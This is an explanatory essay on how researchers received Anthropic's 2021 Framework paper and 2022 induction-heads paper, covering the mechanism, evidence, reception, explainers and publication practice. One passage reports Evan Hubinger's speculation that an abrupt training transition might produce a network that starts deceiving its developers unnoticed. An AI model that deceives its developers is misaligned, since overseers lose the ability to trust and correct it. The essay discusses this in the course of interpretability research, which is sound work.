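# How researchers received the transformer circuits and induction-head papers of 2021 and 2022

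## What the two papers claimed

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer a neural network by working out what procedure the numbers it acquired in training carry out. Until 2021 most such work dealt with networks that recognise images. Two long articles from the AI company Anthropic extended it to transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3 and the large language models that followed. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (the Framework paper), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, appeared on 22 December 2021. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (the induction-heads paper), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, followed on 8 March 2022. Largely the same people wrote both papers, and Anthropic published them on a website of its own without peer review.

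The Framework paper claimed that researchers can reverse-engineer very small transformers almost completely, and that two-layer transformers contain a mechanism, the induction head, which continues patterns from earlier in the text. The induction-heads paper went much further, proposing that this mechanism may account for most of large models' ability to use earlier text to improve their predictions. The evidence is far better for small models than for large ones, as the authors said at the time.

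### Tokens, loss and the parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The vocabulary in the Framework paper has about 50,000 of them. A rare name like "Dursley" has no token of its own, so it is split into pieces such as "D", "urs" and "ley". Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The loss measures how poorly the model predicted. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6.

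A transformer keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each position in the text. The vector begins as an encoding of the token at that position, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since layers affect one another only by reading from it and adding to it. The vector can hold several kinds of information at once because different layers can write to different subspaces, or sets of directions, within it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

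Layers come in two types. An attention layer is a set of attention heads working in parallel, and only these heads move information from one position to another. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

An attention head uses the residual stream to compute a small query vector at the current position, and small key and value vectors at that position and every earlier one. It multiplies the query with each key and gives more weight to positions whose keys match the query better. It then adds the weighted average of the values to the residual stream at the current position.

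Textbook descriptions give each head four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. The Framework paper's central move was to group them in pairs. The product W_Qᵀ W_K fixes where the head attends, through A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x), where x is the residual stream and A the resulting table of attention weights. The product W_O W_V fixes what the head moves once it attends somewhere. If one then multiplies by the matrix that turns tokens into vectors (W_E) and the matrix that turns vectors into logits (W_U), each pair becomes a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

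- The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, scores how strongly any token attends to any other.
- The OV circuit, W_U W_O W_V W_E, gives the effect on every possible next token of attending to a given one.

Such a table has about 2.5 billion entries, far too many to read, but each entry, unlike a raw parameter, has a meaning in terms of words.

### From lookup tables to an induction head

Elhage and colleagues began with a transformer that had no layers, then added them. Without layers, a transformer can only predict the next token from the present one, so at best it learns which pairs are common, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". A single attention layer adds skip-trigrams, their term for patterns in which an earlier token and the present one together change the odds of the next. They read many of these directly from the weights, including mistaken ones. For example, a head that makes both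 "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because separate tables determine where the head attends and what it outputs, so the model cannot fit all three words jointly.

By the authors' test, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model used a significant share of their capacity for copying. The copying is crude, because a one-layer head can repeat "ley" after "urs" only if training has already linked the two. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022) illustrated the limit with an invented surname, "Gigamuru", which a one-layer model cannot complete from context because it has learned no associations for the name.

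A second attention layer removes this limit, because a later head can use an earlier head's output. The Framework paper calls this composition and names three forms, Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition, after the query, key and value vectors that the earlier output can affect. In the paper's two-layer model, nearly all the important composition was K-composition, which formed induction heads.

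Suppose a text contains "D", "urs", "ley", and some sentences later "D", "urs" again. The model has to predict what follows the second "urs".

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of the first "ley" now carries two pieces of information: its own token, "ley", and in a separate subspace a record that the token before it was "urs".
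2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at the second "urs" from the current token. The query amounts to "urs".
3. The keys come from what the previous-token head wrote. The key at the first "ley" is therefore also "urs". Query and key match, and most of the head's attention goes to that position.
4. The value comes from the token that actually stands there. The OV circuit copies it to the output, and the logit of "ley" goes up.

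The mechanism depends on shifting the keys by one place. Olsson and colleagues remark in a note that the identity of the attended token hardly affects where the head attends but is crucial to what it then outputs. The shift requires more than one layer because a lone head scores a position using only the token there and the current token, with no access to the token before that position.

These steps don't depend on a learned link between "urs" and "ley", so the procedure should work for tokens in any order. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also checked the weights directly. A matrix that copies should map tokens to themselves and so have mostly positive eigenvalues. Every induction head in the model scored near the positive extreme on this measure, both for matching (QK) and for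 copying (OV). They warned that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof. When a head finds no earlier match, it attends to the first token of the text and contributes nothing.

Anthropic later found a bug in the code behind one diagram of the Framework paper. The corrected version shows more composition than the original, with two of the induction heads also drawing on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The correction did not change the K-composition with the previous-token head. The induction-heads paper also reports signs of a different mechanism for the same behaviour in GPT-2, in which an earlier head passes along the position of a previous match and the induction head attends to the position after it. "Induction head" can therefore mean either a behaviour or a particular circuit.

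### How far the Framework paper reached

The models in the Framework paper have at most two layers and no MLP layers, whereas GPT-3 has 96 attention layers alternating with MLP layers. The authors also left out biases and layer normalisation (a rescaling step), but considered those omissions superficial. They called the lack of MLP layers "a major weakness of our work". They had tried to understand individual neurons in MLP layers but had made little progress.

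"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" said that "we can probably only understand a small portion" of large models with its method. MLP layers make up two thirds of the parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so the method can explain less than the remaining third. Even for one-layer models, the paper claimed only the kind of understanding one can have of a huge linear regression, where the algorithm is no mystery but nobody can hold all of it in mind. It also said that most of its mathematical observations were not new in themselves.

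"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" claimed that many induction heads also form in large models, from the same building block as in small ones, and that these heads appear to be "a central driver of in-context learning" at every size. It left the evidence for this to the second paper, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads."

### What the induction-heads paper measured

In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text in its input to predict better. Many people know it from GPT-3 as few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task and the model does the next one. Olsson and colleagues defined it more broadly, as the fall in loss from early to late tokens in a text. This definition works without a choice of tasks, but they noted the drawback that it doesn't isolate any particular ability.

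"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines a model's in-context learning score as its loss at the 500th token minus its loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. By the 50th token the language and type of document are usually clear, and the 500th is near the end of the 512-token samples. The paper describes the two positions as somewhat arbitrary and reports that others led to the same conclusions. The score is negative when context helps, though the paper usually gives its size as a positive number. A score of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token, on geometric average, about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

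The definition of an induction head also changed. The Framework paper had described its definition as covering a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. Reading mechanisms off the weights is much harder in large models with MLP layers, so the new definition was purely behavioural. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Researchers can run this test on a model of any size, but passing it does not show that the head uses the two-step circuit described above.

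"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" used these measures to follow models through training and found an abrupt transition, which it calls the phase change. It puts the transition at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, perhaps the first 1 or 2 percent of training for large models, though its notes on the small models give 1 to 3 billion. The in-context learning score rises from below 0.15 nats before the transition to about 0.4 after it, and stays there. In the same window, heads begin to pass the prefix-matching test and the loss curve shows a visible bump, but one-layer models show none of these changes.

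"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" illustrates the phase change with the opening of a Harry Potter novel. During the change, the model shows two effects that an induction head would produce. It gets much better at predicting the end of "Dursleys", which has occurred before, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier instances of "Mrs" led to "Dursley".

After the phase change, a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters have about the same in-context learning score. The large model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score doesn't cover. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" calls this finding "strange". It suggests that the score leaves out much of what people find impressive about in-context learning in large models, since nobody would expect a two-layer model to match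 them on few-shot tasks.

### Six arguments and their strength

The hypothesis was that induction heads, in large models, do a looser version of the same matching. They find an earlier token similar to the present one and predict something similar to what followed it, and heads of this sort perform the majority of all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues offered what they called "preliminary and indirect evidence" for it, from 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. An ablation removes a component's output in order to see how much the model depended on it. The smallest models had one layer and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The six arguments were these:

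1. In models with more than one layer, induction heads form in the same short window in which in-context learning jumps.
2. A change of architecture that makes induction heads easier to form shifts the jump in in-context learning with them.
3. Removing induction heads from small models at test time greatly reduces in-context learning.
4. In a large model, some heads that copy random sequences also translate or match abstract patterns.
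5. The circuit known from small models must contribute something to in-context learning, and it could do looser matching if it worked on more abstract representations.
6. The measurements look so alike from small models to large ones that a shared mechanism is the simplest explanation.

The second and third arguments involve intervention and provide most of the support. For the second, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes models whose heads use "smeared keys". The key at position j becomes a mixture of its own key and the previous one, σ(α)k_j + (1 − σ(α))k_{j−1}, with the proportion learned in training. This gives a single layer information that it would otherwise need a previous-token head to get. If induction heads drive the jump, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and they did. Two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. The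 prediction could easily have failed, so this is good evidence that induction is the minimal mechanism for the jump, though it doesn't show whether larger models add other mechanisms.

For the third argument, the authors deleted heads one at a time from models of up to six layers. In attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning. In models with MLP layers, they judged the result only suggestive, because in-context learning could also arise from interactions between attention and MLP layers, which would make the effect of deleting a single head harder to interpret. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, since the compute needed for a complete set grows faster than model size, and they trained smeared-key models with only one and two layers.

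The fourth argument does concern the 13-billion-parameter model, but it rests on three hand-picked heads. One copies text literally. Another attends to the matching words when the model translates between English, French and German. The third handles lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the digit depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. All three heads do well on prefix matching, but the translation head scores only 0.20 on copying, against 0.89 for the literal copier. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" notes that the translation head's direct effect on the output is blurred and speculates that later layers process it further. The paper claims only that these three heads make the hypothesis plausible, which they do.

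Olsson and colleagues included a table rating their evidence that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and, separately, that they contribute the majority of it. For small attention-only models, they rated the evidence strong and causal for both claims. For small models with MLP layers, they rated it strong and causal for "some", and medium and causal for "majority". For large models, they rated it medium for both claims, but the evidence was correlational and mechanistic for "some" and only correlational for "majority". The headline hypothesis, that induction heads contribute the majority of in-context learning in large models, therefore has the weakest support in the table.

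"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also lists specific ways its argument could be wrong. The large models had only 14 or 15 saved snapshots each, compared with 200 for the small ones, so two changes that fall between the same snapshots may have happened further apart than they appear. Each model was trained only once. Most importantly, the two changes might share a cause. The phase change may be the point at which a model first learns to compose its layers, and induction heads may be one of several results. Larger models have more heads and so more room for other kinds of composition, which together might contribute more to in-context learning than induction does. The in-context learning score could also stay constant after the phase change even if new mechanisms took over later in training. I expect any serious critic to begin with these points, which the paper already includes.

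### Who was likely to read them

Safety researchers were an obvious audience. Many of them discuss work on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked websites whose posts and comments serve much of the purpose that journals serve in other fields. The Framework paper opens with the hope that reverse engineering might explain current models' safety problems and help anticipate those of future models. The induction-heads paper addresses a worry specific to that community, mesa-optimization, in which a trained model develops its own optimization process. In-context learning seemed a possible instance of this, but Olsson and colleagues reported no evidence that it was. Both papers thank Evan Hubinger, who helped put forward the idea of mesa-optimization, for correspondence.

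Academics in natural language processing (NLP) had for several years examined attention heads in models such as Google's BERT. This interpretability research centred on the Association for Computational Linguistics and its BlackboxNLP workshop. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged it and said their own work differed mainly in its goal, which was to explain the mechanism from end to end, whereas earlier studies had mostly described attention patterns. NLP researchers therefore already knew about heads and attention patterns but were less familiar with the vocabulary of circuits and residual streams.

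The phase change was the attraction for machine learning academics. It tied a visible event in the loss curve to identifiable parts of the network, and Olsson and colleagues presented it as a possible bridge between interpretability and the study of how networks learn. Their acknowledgements include Percy Liang of Stanford and Aleksander Madry of MIT alongside safety researchers such as Paul Christiano. Quanta Magazine's article on both papers, published on 14 April 2022, included comments from people at the Technion, Harvard, OpenAI and the start-up Conjecture. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, a paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, treated the existence of induction heads as well established and asked why a model forms several of them and why they emerge when they do.

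## Early praise, and how clear readers found the papers

The earliest public response on record came from the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. In December 2021, within days of the Framework paper's release, he wrote on the Alignment Forum that it was "clearly the most exciting progress in transparency and interpretability in general since Circuits". Circuits was a series of articles on image-recognition networks that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. Chris Olah, the lead author of its first article, also led the Framework paper.

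Hubinger is one of five people whose correspondence the Framework paper credits with clarifying its authors' thinking, and it calls their feedback generous and detailed. His post is therefore good evidence of what a well-informed safety researcher valued in the work, but weaker evidence of how it struck readers who were new to it.

Hubinger's praise also covered the YouTube videos that Anthropic had released with the paper, all of which he watched. The second half of the videos dealt with what he called the "induction bump", the bump in the loss curve that marks the phase change. Most readers could then find those results only on video. A co-author replied under the post that the Framework paper covered roughly the first half of the videos and that a second paper would deal with the bump. That second paper was the induction-heads paper of March 2022.

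### What Hubinger valued and what he thought was missing

Hubinger liked that the work focused on a model's building blocks, with the hope of eventually reverse engineering the whole model. He contrasted this with tools that help people predict what a model will do, but whose output may not correspond to anything the model is doing. The difference matters for safety because a prediction tool can work well on familiar inputs and then fail on unfamiliar ones, where safety researchers expect trouble.

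Hubinger found the phase change even more fascinating. To his knowledge, nobody had previously given a detailed circuit-level account of an abrupt change during training. Many stories about how a network might become dangerous, for instance by starting to deceive its developers, assume such a transition. Hubinger thought the induction bump suggested that other phase changes might go unnoticed in future training runs, or might already have gone unnoticed in finished ones. The bump is easy to overlook in the average loss and becomes obvious only when one breaks the loss down by token.

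This is a reasonable argument for studying training curves more closely, but it offers little evidence about deception. Researchers found that one harmless ability arrived suddenly, and they could tie its arrival to particular attention heads. A harmful disposition might not arrive in the same way or leave a comparable trace.

Hubinger's main reservation was about how induction heads combine. He accepted that they were a basic mechanism behind models' ability to learn from context, which he called meta-learning, but thought this mostly led to "a big open research question" about how such simple parts produce the complicated behaviour of large models. In a footnote he asked what a model made only of many layers of induction heads could compute, and whether it would be Turing complete (able in principle to carry out any computation). He wondered whether induction heads explain why language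 models get stuck in loops, since a head that continues earlier patterns will tend to continue the model's own repetitions. He also asked how a model could learn from context when to expect a vowel or a consonant, using only induction. In a second footnote he said he was surprised that larger models did not gain relatively more from context after the bump than small ones.

The most enthusiastic comment under the post came from a user named A Ray, who called the work "head-and-shoulders, the best language model interpretability work to date". Ray admired the thorough theory and the detailed real examples, but gave this as a first impression and expected to have more to say after spending longer with the material. Ray also proposed changing the order of a transformer's layers to see how the circuits changed.

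Another reader asked whether Anthropic would use the findings to design models that were easier to interpret, and sketched one with separate slots for the subject, the verb and so on. The reader also suspected that ordinary transformers had too few built-in constraints to be efficient. Ideas like these worried some safety researchers, because an insight that makes models easier to understand may also make them more capable. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both papers who had since left Anthropic, said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that this was by far his best guess at how his work could do more harm than good. He gave the induction-heads paper as an example. A recent proposal for a rival to the transformer included a long comparison with induction heads, and Nanda thought they might have inspired the design, though he did not know whether the new architecture was any good.

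### The reception outside the safety community

An April 2022 article in Quanta Magazine is the best record of what other researchers thought in the first months. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, who works on NLP interpretability, was "very positive" about the Framework paper and called it novel. He praised it for characterising how transformers work "in the very simple case", which is all the paper claimed to do. Belinkov is not named in the paper's acknowledgements, so his opinion is more independent than Hubinger's. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard said that the researchers "are starting to decipher the recipe", but he too had given them detailed feedback, and he is named first in the acknowledgements.

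Within six weeks of the induction-heads paper's publication, two of the people the magazine quoted had drawn different conclusions from it. Connor Leahy of Conjecture said that the paper's finding in toy models "translates to the larger models". Jacob Hilton of OpenAI said that the paper did not claim to explain the entire mechanism, "only that the induction heads seem to be involved". Hilton's description is closer to the paper's evidence for large models and more modest than its main hypothesis.

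The Framework paper became well known fairly quickly, at least among people who followed the subject. In October 2022, dmm (2022) called it "the famous Anthropic paper" in a personal blog post, *Grokking is (more or less) solved*. Two NLP researchers, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), later wrote in *Mechanistic?* that the discoveries "excited" the NLP interpretability community. Earlier work had described individual heads that behaved predictably, whereas the new papers interpreted the interaction between pairs of heads. Saphra and Wiegreffe's account of the excitement carries some weight because they are quite critical of the mechanistic interpretability movement in other respects.

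### Which ideas caught on

Other people started to think in the Framework paper's terms, which is one sign that they found it clear.

Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream" to the common term "embedding", partly because the vector at one position often carries information about other tokens as well, which "embedding" obscures. By October 2024, students could meet the new term in *Formulation*, notes for a course at David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) list the residual stream there beside attention and feedforward networks as things a researcher needs to talk about. They also want a common notation and more care about what each term means, so researchers had apparently adopted the term before agreeing on its definition. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, another project involving Bau, takes it as established that language models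 copy text one token at a time with induction heads, and examines whether they can also copy by meaning.

NLP researchers adopted the method as well as the terminology. The Framework paper interpreted weight matrices as tables over the vocabulary, and within a year some NLP researchers had extended this approach to all the weights of a trained transformer, including the MLP layers that the paper had left out.

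The blogger Chris McCormick (2025) presents attention in equations that are mathematically equivalent to the usual ones and less efficient to run, but which he strongly believes give a better mental model. Elhage and colleagues had also chosen clarity over efficiency, and remarked that implementing attention in their form would be horribly inefficient. McCormick could not believe he had not heard these ideas before, and thought for a while that he might have made a big discovery. His reaction supports the claim that the ideas are illuminating, but it also shows that more than three years after publication they had not reached someone who was writing tutorials on transformers.

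In a February 2023 note attached to the Framework paper, Olah observed that people increasingly cited induction heads in the debate over whether neural networks understand anything, and gave a talk by the philosopher Raphaël Millière as an example. Olah guessed that this was because they offer a concrete middle ground, a network "implementing an algorithm". An induction head does more than recite memorised word pairs, but few people would call its matching and copying understanding. The example makes the debate more precise because both sides can agree on what the network is doing, even if they disagree about whether to call it understanding.

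### Where readers got stuck

Nanda, who co-wrote the Framework paper, called it the coolest paper he had ever had the privilege of working on, but also "very long and dense and at times confusing", in *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. He recorded himself reading it aloud for three hours and commenting on which parts people underrated, which were "a bit of a waste of time", and which he thought did or did not replicate. He stressed that his co-authors might not share his views. The paper's statement of contributions credits him with "major pedagogical improvements to the draft", so he was in a good position to judge its clarity.

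The authors had made other efforts to help. They supplied the videos, a set of exercises and a short introduction to the notation. Even so, the first explainer by a reader appeared on 24 December 2021, two days after the paper. Tom Lieberum wrote *Understanding the tensor product formulation in Transformer Circuits* because he had not understood one formula when he first read it. The formula gives the output of an attention head:

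h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x

The variable x can be pictured as a table with one row for each position in the text and one column for each entry of the residual-stream vector. The attention weights A mix the rows, which moves information between positions. The product W_O W_V acts on each row separately and changes the content of the information. In ordinary matrix notation, the result is A x (W_O W_V)ᵀ. The tensor product symbol, ⊗, shows that the two operations don't interfere with each other because they work on different sides of the table. This formally expresses the paper's claim that where a head attends is separable from what it moves.

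Lieberum worked through the missing steps one matrix at a time and concluded that the same rewriting works for any product of three matrices. He admitted that this was already in the paper's introduction to tensor products, but it "didn't click" until he had done the steps himself. A commenter then pointed out that Lieberum had wrongly defined the tensor product space as the set of all products v ⊗ w, when it also contains sums of such products that don't reduce to a single product. Lieberum corrected the mistake. The difficulty was in the notation, and readers who knew matrix multiplication could get past it with an extra page of algebra.

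Explainers kept appearing for nearly two years. Nanda and Charles Frye posted the first part of a video walkthrough of the induction-heads paper in November 2022. Callum McDougall followed in January 2023 with *Induction heads illustrated*, a set of diagrams of the circuit. One grateful reader had read the paper and watched a video, but needed the diagrams to get a feel for how subspaces and composition work. LessWrong's page for the tag *Transformer Circuits* lists more explainers from 2023, including a worked example by Felix Hofstätter in April and an analogy by McDougall in May. The two highest-scoring posts on that page are Jordan Taylor's guide to drawing tensor calculations as diagrams and the second version of Nanda's annotated reading list. In the first version, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, he had told newcomers which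 parts of each paper to study closely, skim or skip.

Newcomers still depended on this kind of material in 2024. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, found that the most accessible introductions were scattered across blogs and lists. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), from two universities and Meta, published a technical primer on how language models work inside, which tried to put years of separate results into context. The large number of explainers is ambiguous evidence of how clear the original papers were, because it also reflects how many people wanted to read them.

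A more serious misunderstanding was about what the papers had shown. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a March 2023 post by someone who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, argued that many readers had merged the two papers' definitions of an induction head. The first paper defined it as a circuit, and the second defined it by a behavioural test. Readers combined the first paper's circuit with the second paper's claims about large models, and so believed that researchers had worked out the mechanism of induction heads in large models, which neither paper claims.

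According to the post, the behavioural test cannot fill the gap because it uses repeated random tokens. These contain none of the grammar or meaning that a head might normally use, so almost the only way to predict the next token is to repeat what followed last time. A head that does something more complicated on real text may therefore fall back on induction during the test. For example, researchers studied how GPT-2 small identifies the person who receives something in a sentence. Two of the heads that copy the right name to the output, and two heads with a different role earlier in the same circuit, all score in the top tenth on both prefix matching and copying. The test would label all four as induction heads, although they do different jobs. The post's author added in a comment that some heads in the same model show the reverse pattern, depending heavily on distant context but scoring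 low on the test.

Even specialists describe the mechanism differently. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that induction heads search for an earlier occurrence of a token "in combination with other heads that attend to the token that follows it". In the Framework paper's circuit, the induction head itself attends to the token after the earlier occurrence. Saphra and Wiegreffe's wording fits the alternative mechanism reported in GPT-2 somewhat better.

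Olah and Nanda, who co-wrote the papers, both commented on drafts of the post about the two definitions, and so helped correct the confusion. In his glossary of the field, Nanda calls the mechanism an "induction circuit" and uses "induction head" for any head that shows the behaviour.

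## Publication on the web without peer review

Nobody outside Anthropic had to approve either paper before it appeared. The company published both as long web pages with interactive figures on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for this line of work. In the Framework paper, a reader can select one attention head, point at a word in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel and see which earlier words the head attends to. Elhage and colleagues also linked to unselected lists of the largest entries in their weight tables, so readers could judge whether the examples in the text were typical.

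The induction-heads paper reached arXiv, the server where most machine learning researchers post preprints, on 24 September 2022, more than six months after its release in March. The Framework paper apparently never appeared there. An arXiv listing makes a paper easier to find and cite, but arXiv does not referee papers, so the September version had received no more formal review than the March version.

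### The journal behind the format

The model for all this was Distill, an online machine learning journal that Chris Olah helped to run and that had published the Circuits series on image-recognition networks. Distill did use peer review. Each article had its own repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and reviewers used the repository's issue tracker, where readers could follow the process (Distill, 2018).

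On 2 July 2021, less than six months before the Framework paper appeared, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that might become permanent. Olah was one of the four people who drafted the statement. The volunteer editors were burnt out, having spent more than 50 hours on some early articles helping authors with diagrams and writing. They had also stopped believing the theory on which they founded the journal, that interactive articles would earn academic credit if a journal published them. They now thought open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and that a journal like theirs made no difference to conservative ones.

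The editors recommended self-publication for most papers because it is fast and lets authors use any format without worrying about a journal's scope. They also thought informal feedback was often better than formal review, because authors are motivated to organise it quickly and their readers are helping someone they know instead of deciding whether to accept a paper.

Distill's editors accepted that journals can catch false results, save readers time and push rival groups to engage with each other's criticism. They doubted that these benefits outweighed the drawbacks, since most papers interest only a handful of specialists, the same people a journal would ask to review them. They wanted reviewers to concentrate on controversial and important papers, and said that reviewers would work far harder on papers they thought mattered.

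By that standard, the induction-heads paper was a strong candidate for outside review. It made a bold claim about the mechanism behind in-context learning, one of the most discussed abilities of large language models, and many people were going to read it. The editors' argument for skipping review is strongest for papers with few readers.

In the statement, the editors also warned that an article on one organisation's blog can look like that organisation's property, which may put off collaborators from elsewhere. They proposed giving each article its own website. The Transformer Circuits Thread is separate from Anthropic's corporate pages, but both papers list Anthropic as their only affiliation, so it was clear to readers that the site was not independent of the company.

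### Reporting evidence before it is conclusive

Olsson and colleagues also published when they did because they thought circumstantial evidence was worth reporting. They could not trace the exact circuits in large models, so they compared themselves to neuroscientists, who gather such evidence about a part of the brain by watching it develop, studying injuries and disturbing it in animals. They wanted others to be able to build on their evidence. They also expected indirect evidence to become common in interpretability, and wanted to "establish a norm of reporting it even when it is not fully conclusive".

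"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" presents a broad hypothesis with warnings attached. A conference referee might well have asked for a narrower claim or for ablations on the large models. The paper includes an overall table of evidence, a table for each of its six arguments, and a section on unexplained results.

Publishing a hypothesis before the evidence is conclusive seems a sensible norm. Conclusive evidence about a model with 13 billion parameters might have taken years, and in the meantime other researchers would have had nothing to test. However, people repeat a hypothesis without the table that came with it. Some readers did so within weeks, as Connor Leahy's remark to Quanta Magazine about larger models shows. Peer review would not have prevented that, although a more cautious main claim might have limited the harm.

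### What stood in for review

Both papers went to outside readers before publication. The Framework paper had five such readers, and the induction-heads paper had fourteen, including the NLP researcher Sam Bowman. Martin Wattenberg and Evan Hubinger read both.

The authors chose the experts who read their drafts, and those experts could not stop publication. The public also cannot see what the experts objected to or how the authors replied, because Anthropic handled these exchanges in private correspondence rather than on a public issue tracker like Distill's. The acknowledgements therefore show that experts read the drafts, but they are poor evidence that the experts agreed with the conclusions.

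As a second substitute for peer review, Olsson and colleagues invited several outsiders who were already studying induction heads to comment on the same page as the paper, following an earlier Distill experiment with discussion articles. Two people commented: Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research and Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam. Both reported finding induction heads in models that Anthropic had not supplied.

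Those checks are useful, but they are not adversarial review. Redwood's project drew partly on Anthropic's work, and Lieberum was also one of the fourteen private correspondents. Lieberum doubted whether it would be worth investigating the shortest context in which induction heads can form, which is the only criticism in either reply. Neither commenter argued against the hypothesis about large models. The Framework paper's similar comment space contains only notes by Olah.

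Corrections came after publication, when readers reported typing errors and broken links. The Framework paper thanks three of these readers by name, and the induction-heads paper has a change log. In February 2023, Olah added a summary of later research to the Framework paper. Web publication suits such updates well because everyone who opens the original sees them.

### The matrix-norm correction

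The one substantial correction concerned the diagram of composition in the Framework paper's two-layer model. For each pair of heads in different layers, Elhage and colleagues wanted to know how much the later head reads of what the earlier head writes. Their score for K-composition was

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

Here W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K belongs to the later head and W_OV = W_O W_V to the earlier one. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the earlier head writes strongly in directions from which the later head reads. The authors then subtracted the score expected from random matrices.

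These matrices are large, but each is the product of much thinner ones. Anthropic had written a library that took advantage of this by reordering products to make the calculation cheaper. For some quantities, that is perfectly safe. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and for a product it is

Tr(AB) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Bⱼᵢ

Swapping A and B gives the same terms in a different order, so Tr(AB) = Tr(BA). AB and BA also have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so a researcher can find the eigenvalues of a 50,000-by-50,000 matrix by working with a 64-by-64 one.

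The Frobenius norm has no such protection. Take two small matrices, with a semicolon separating the rows:

A = (1 0 ; 0 0) and B = (0 1 ; 0 0)

The product AB = (0 1 ; 0 0) has norm 1, while BA = (0 0 ; 0 0) has norm 0. Both have trace 0, so comparing only their traces would not have revealed the difference.

When AB is applied to a vector (x, y), B acts first and moves the second coordinate into first place, giving (y, 0), which A leaves unchanged. In BA, A acts first and deletes the second coordinate, giving (x, 0). B then moves the zero into first place, giving (0, 0), so no signal gets through in this order.

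The rule breaks down in general because the squared norm of AB is Tr(AᵀA BBᵀ), while the squared norm of BA is Tr(BᵀB AAᵀ). Rotating the factors inside either trace leaves its value unchanged, but no rotation turns the first expression into the second.

The authors wanted the Frobenius norm of W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V. Anthropic's library moved a factor from one end of the product to the other, even though this can change the norm, and computed, for example, the norm of W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ. Olah suggested that whoever wrote the code may have applied the rule for eigenvalues to singular values, which determine the Frobenius norm.

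The bug put the earlier head's value weights next to the later head's query weights. The result was large when the later head built its query from the same kind of information that the earlier head had moved. This was the case for an induction head and its previous-token head, since both work with token identity. The bug therefore highlighted the pairs the authors were most interested in and hid other kinds of composition, which made the model look tidier than it was.

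The original text said that the only significant composition in the model was K-composition with a single first-layer head. This was wrong, because the corrected diagram also shows composition with a head that attends to the last several tokens.

The main conclusion still held, that the induction heads rely on K-composition with a previous-token head. It also rested on the tests with repeated random tokens and with eigenvalues, neither of which used this norm. In a separate ablation, V-composition had contributed little to the model's performance.

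Peer review would probably not have caught the mistake, because it was in a supporting library and referees seldom inspect code at that level. Anthropic handled the correction well. It left the faulty diagram in place under a warning, showed the corrected version beside the original further down the page, and published the formulas for what the library had actually computed.

### The objections from NLP

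The best-documented complaints about publication were made in 2023 and 2024, and most concern the habits of the mechanistic interpretability community. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 its members shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers and at invitation-only workshops, and rarely posted it even on arXiv. Many NLP researchers did not know the work existed, and people on the forums may have taken their absence for a lack of interest.

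Two groups were therefore studying the same kind of model with similar methods and had few chances to correct each other. NLP researchers complained that newcomers were reinventing established tools and failing to cite earlier work. They also saw old arguments return, such as whether a correlation between a component and a behaviour shows that the component causes the behaviour. A referee from NLP might have pointed out the earlier work before the new results spread.

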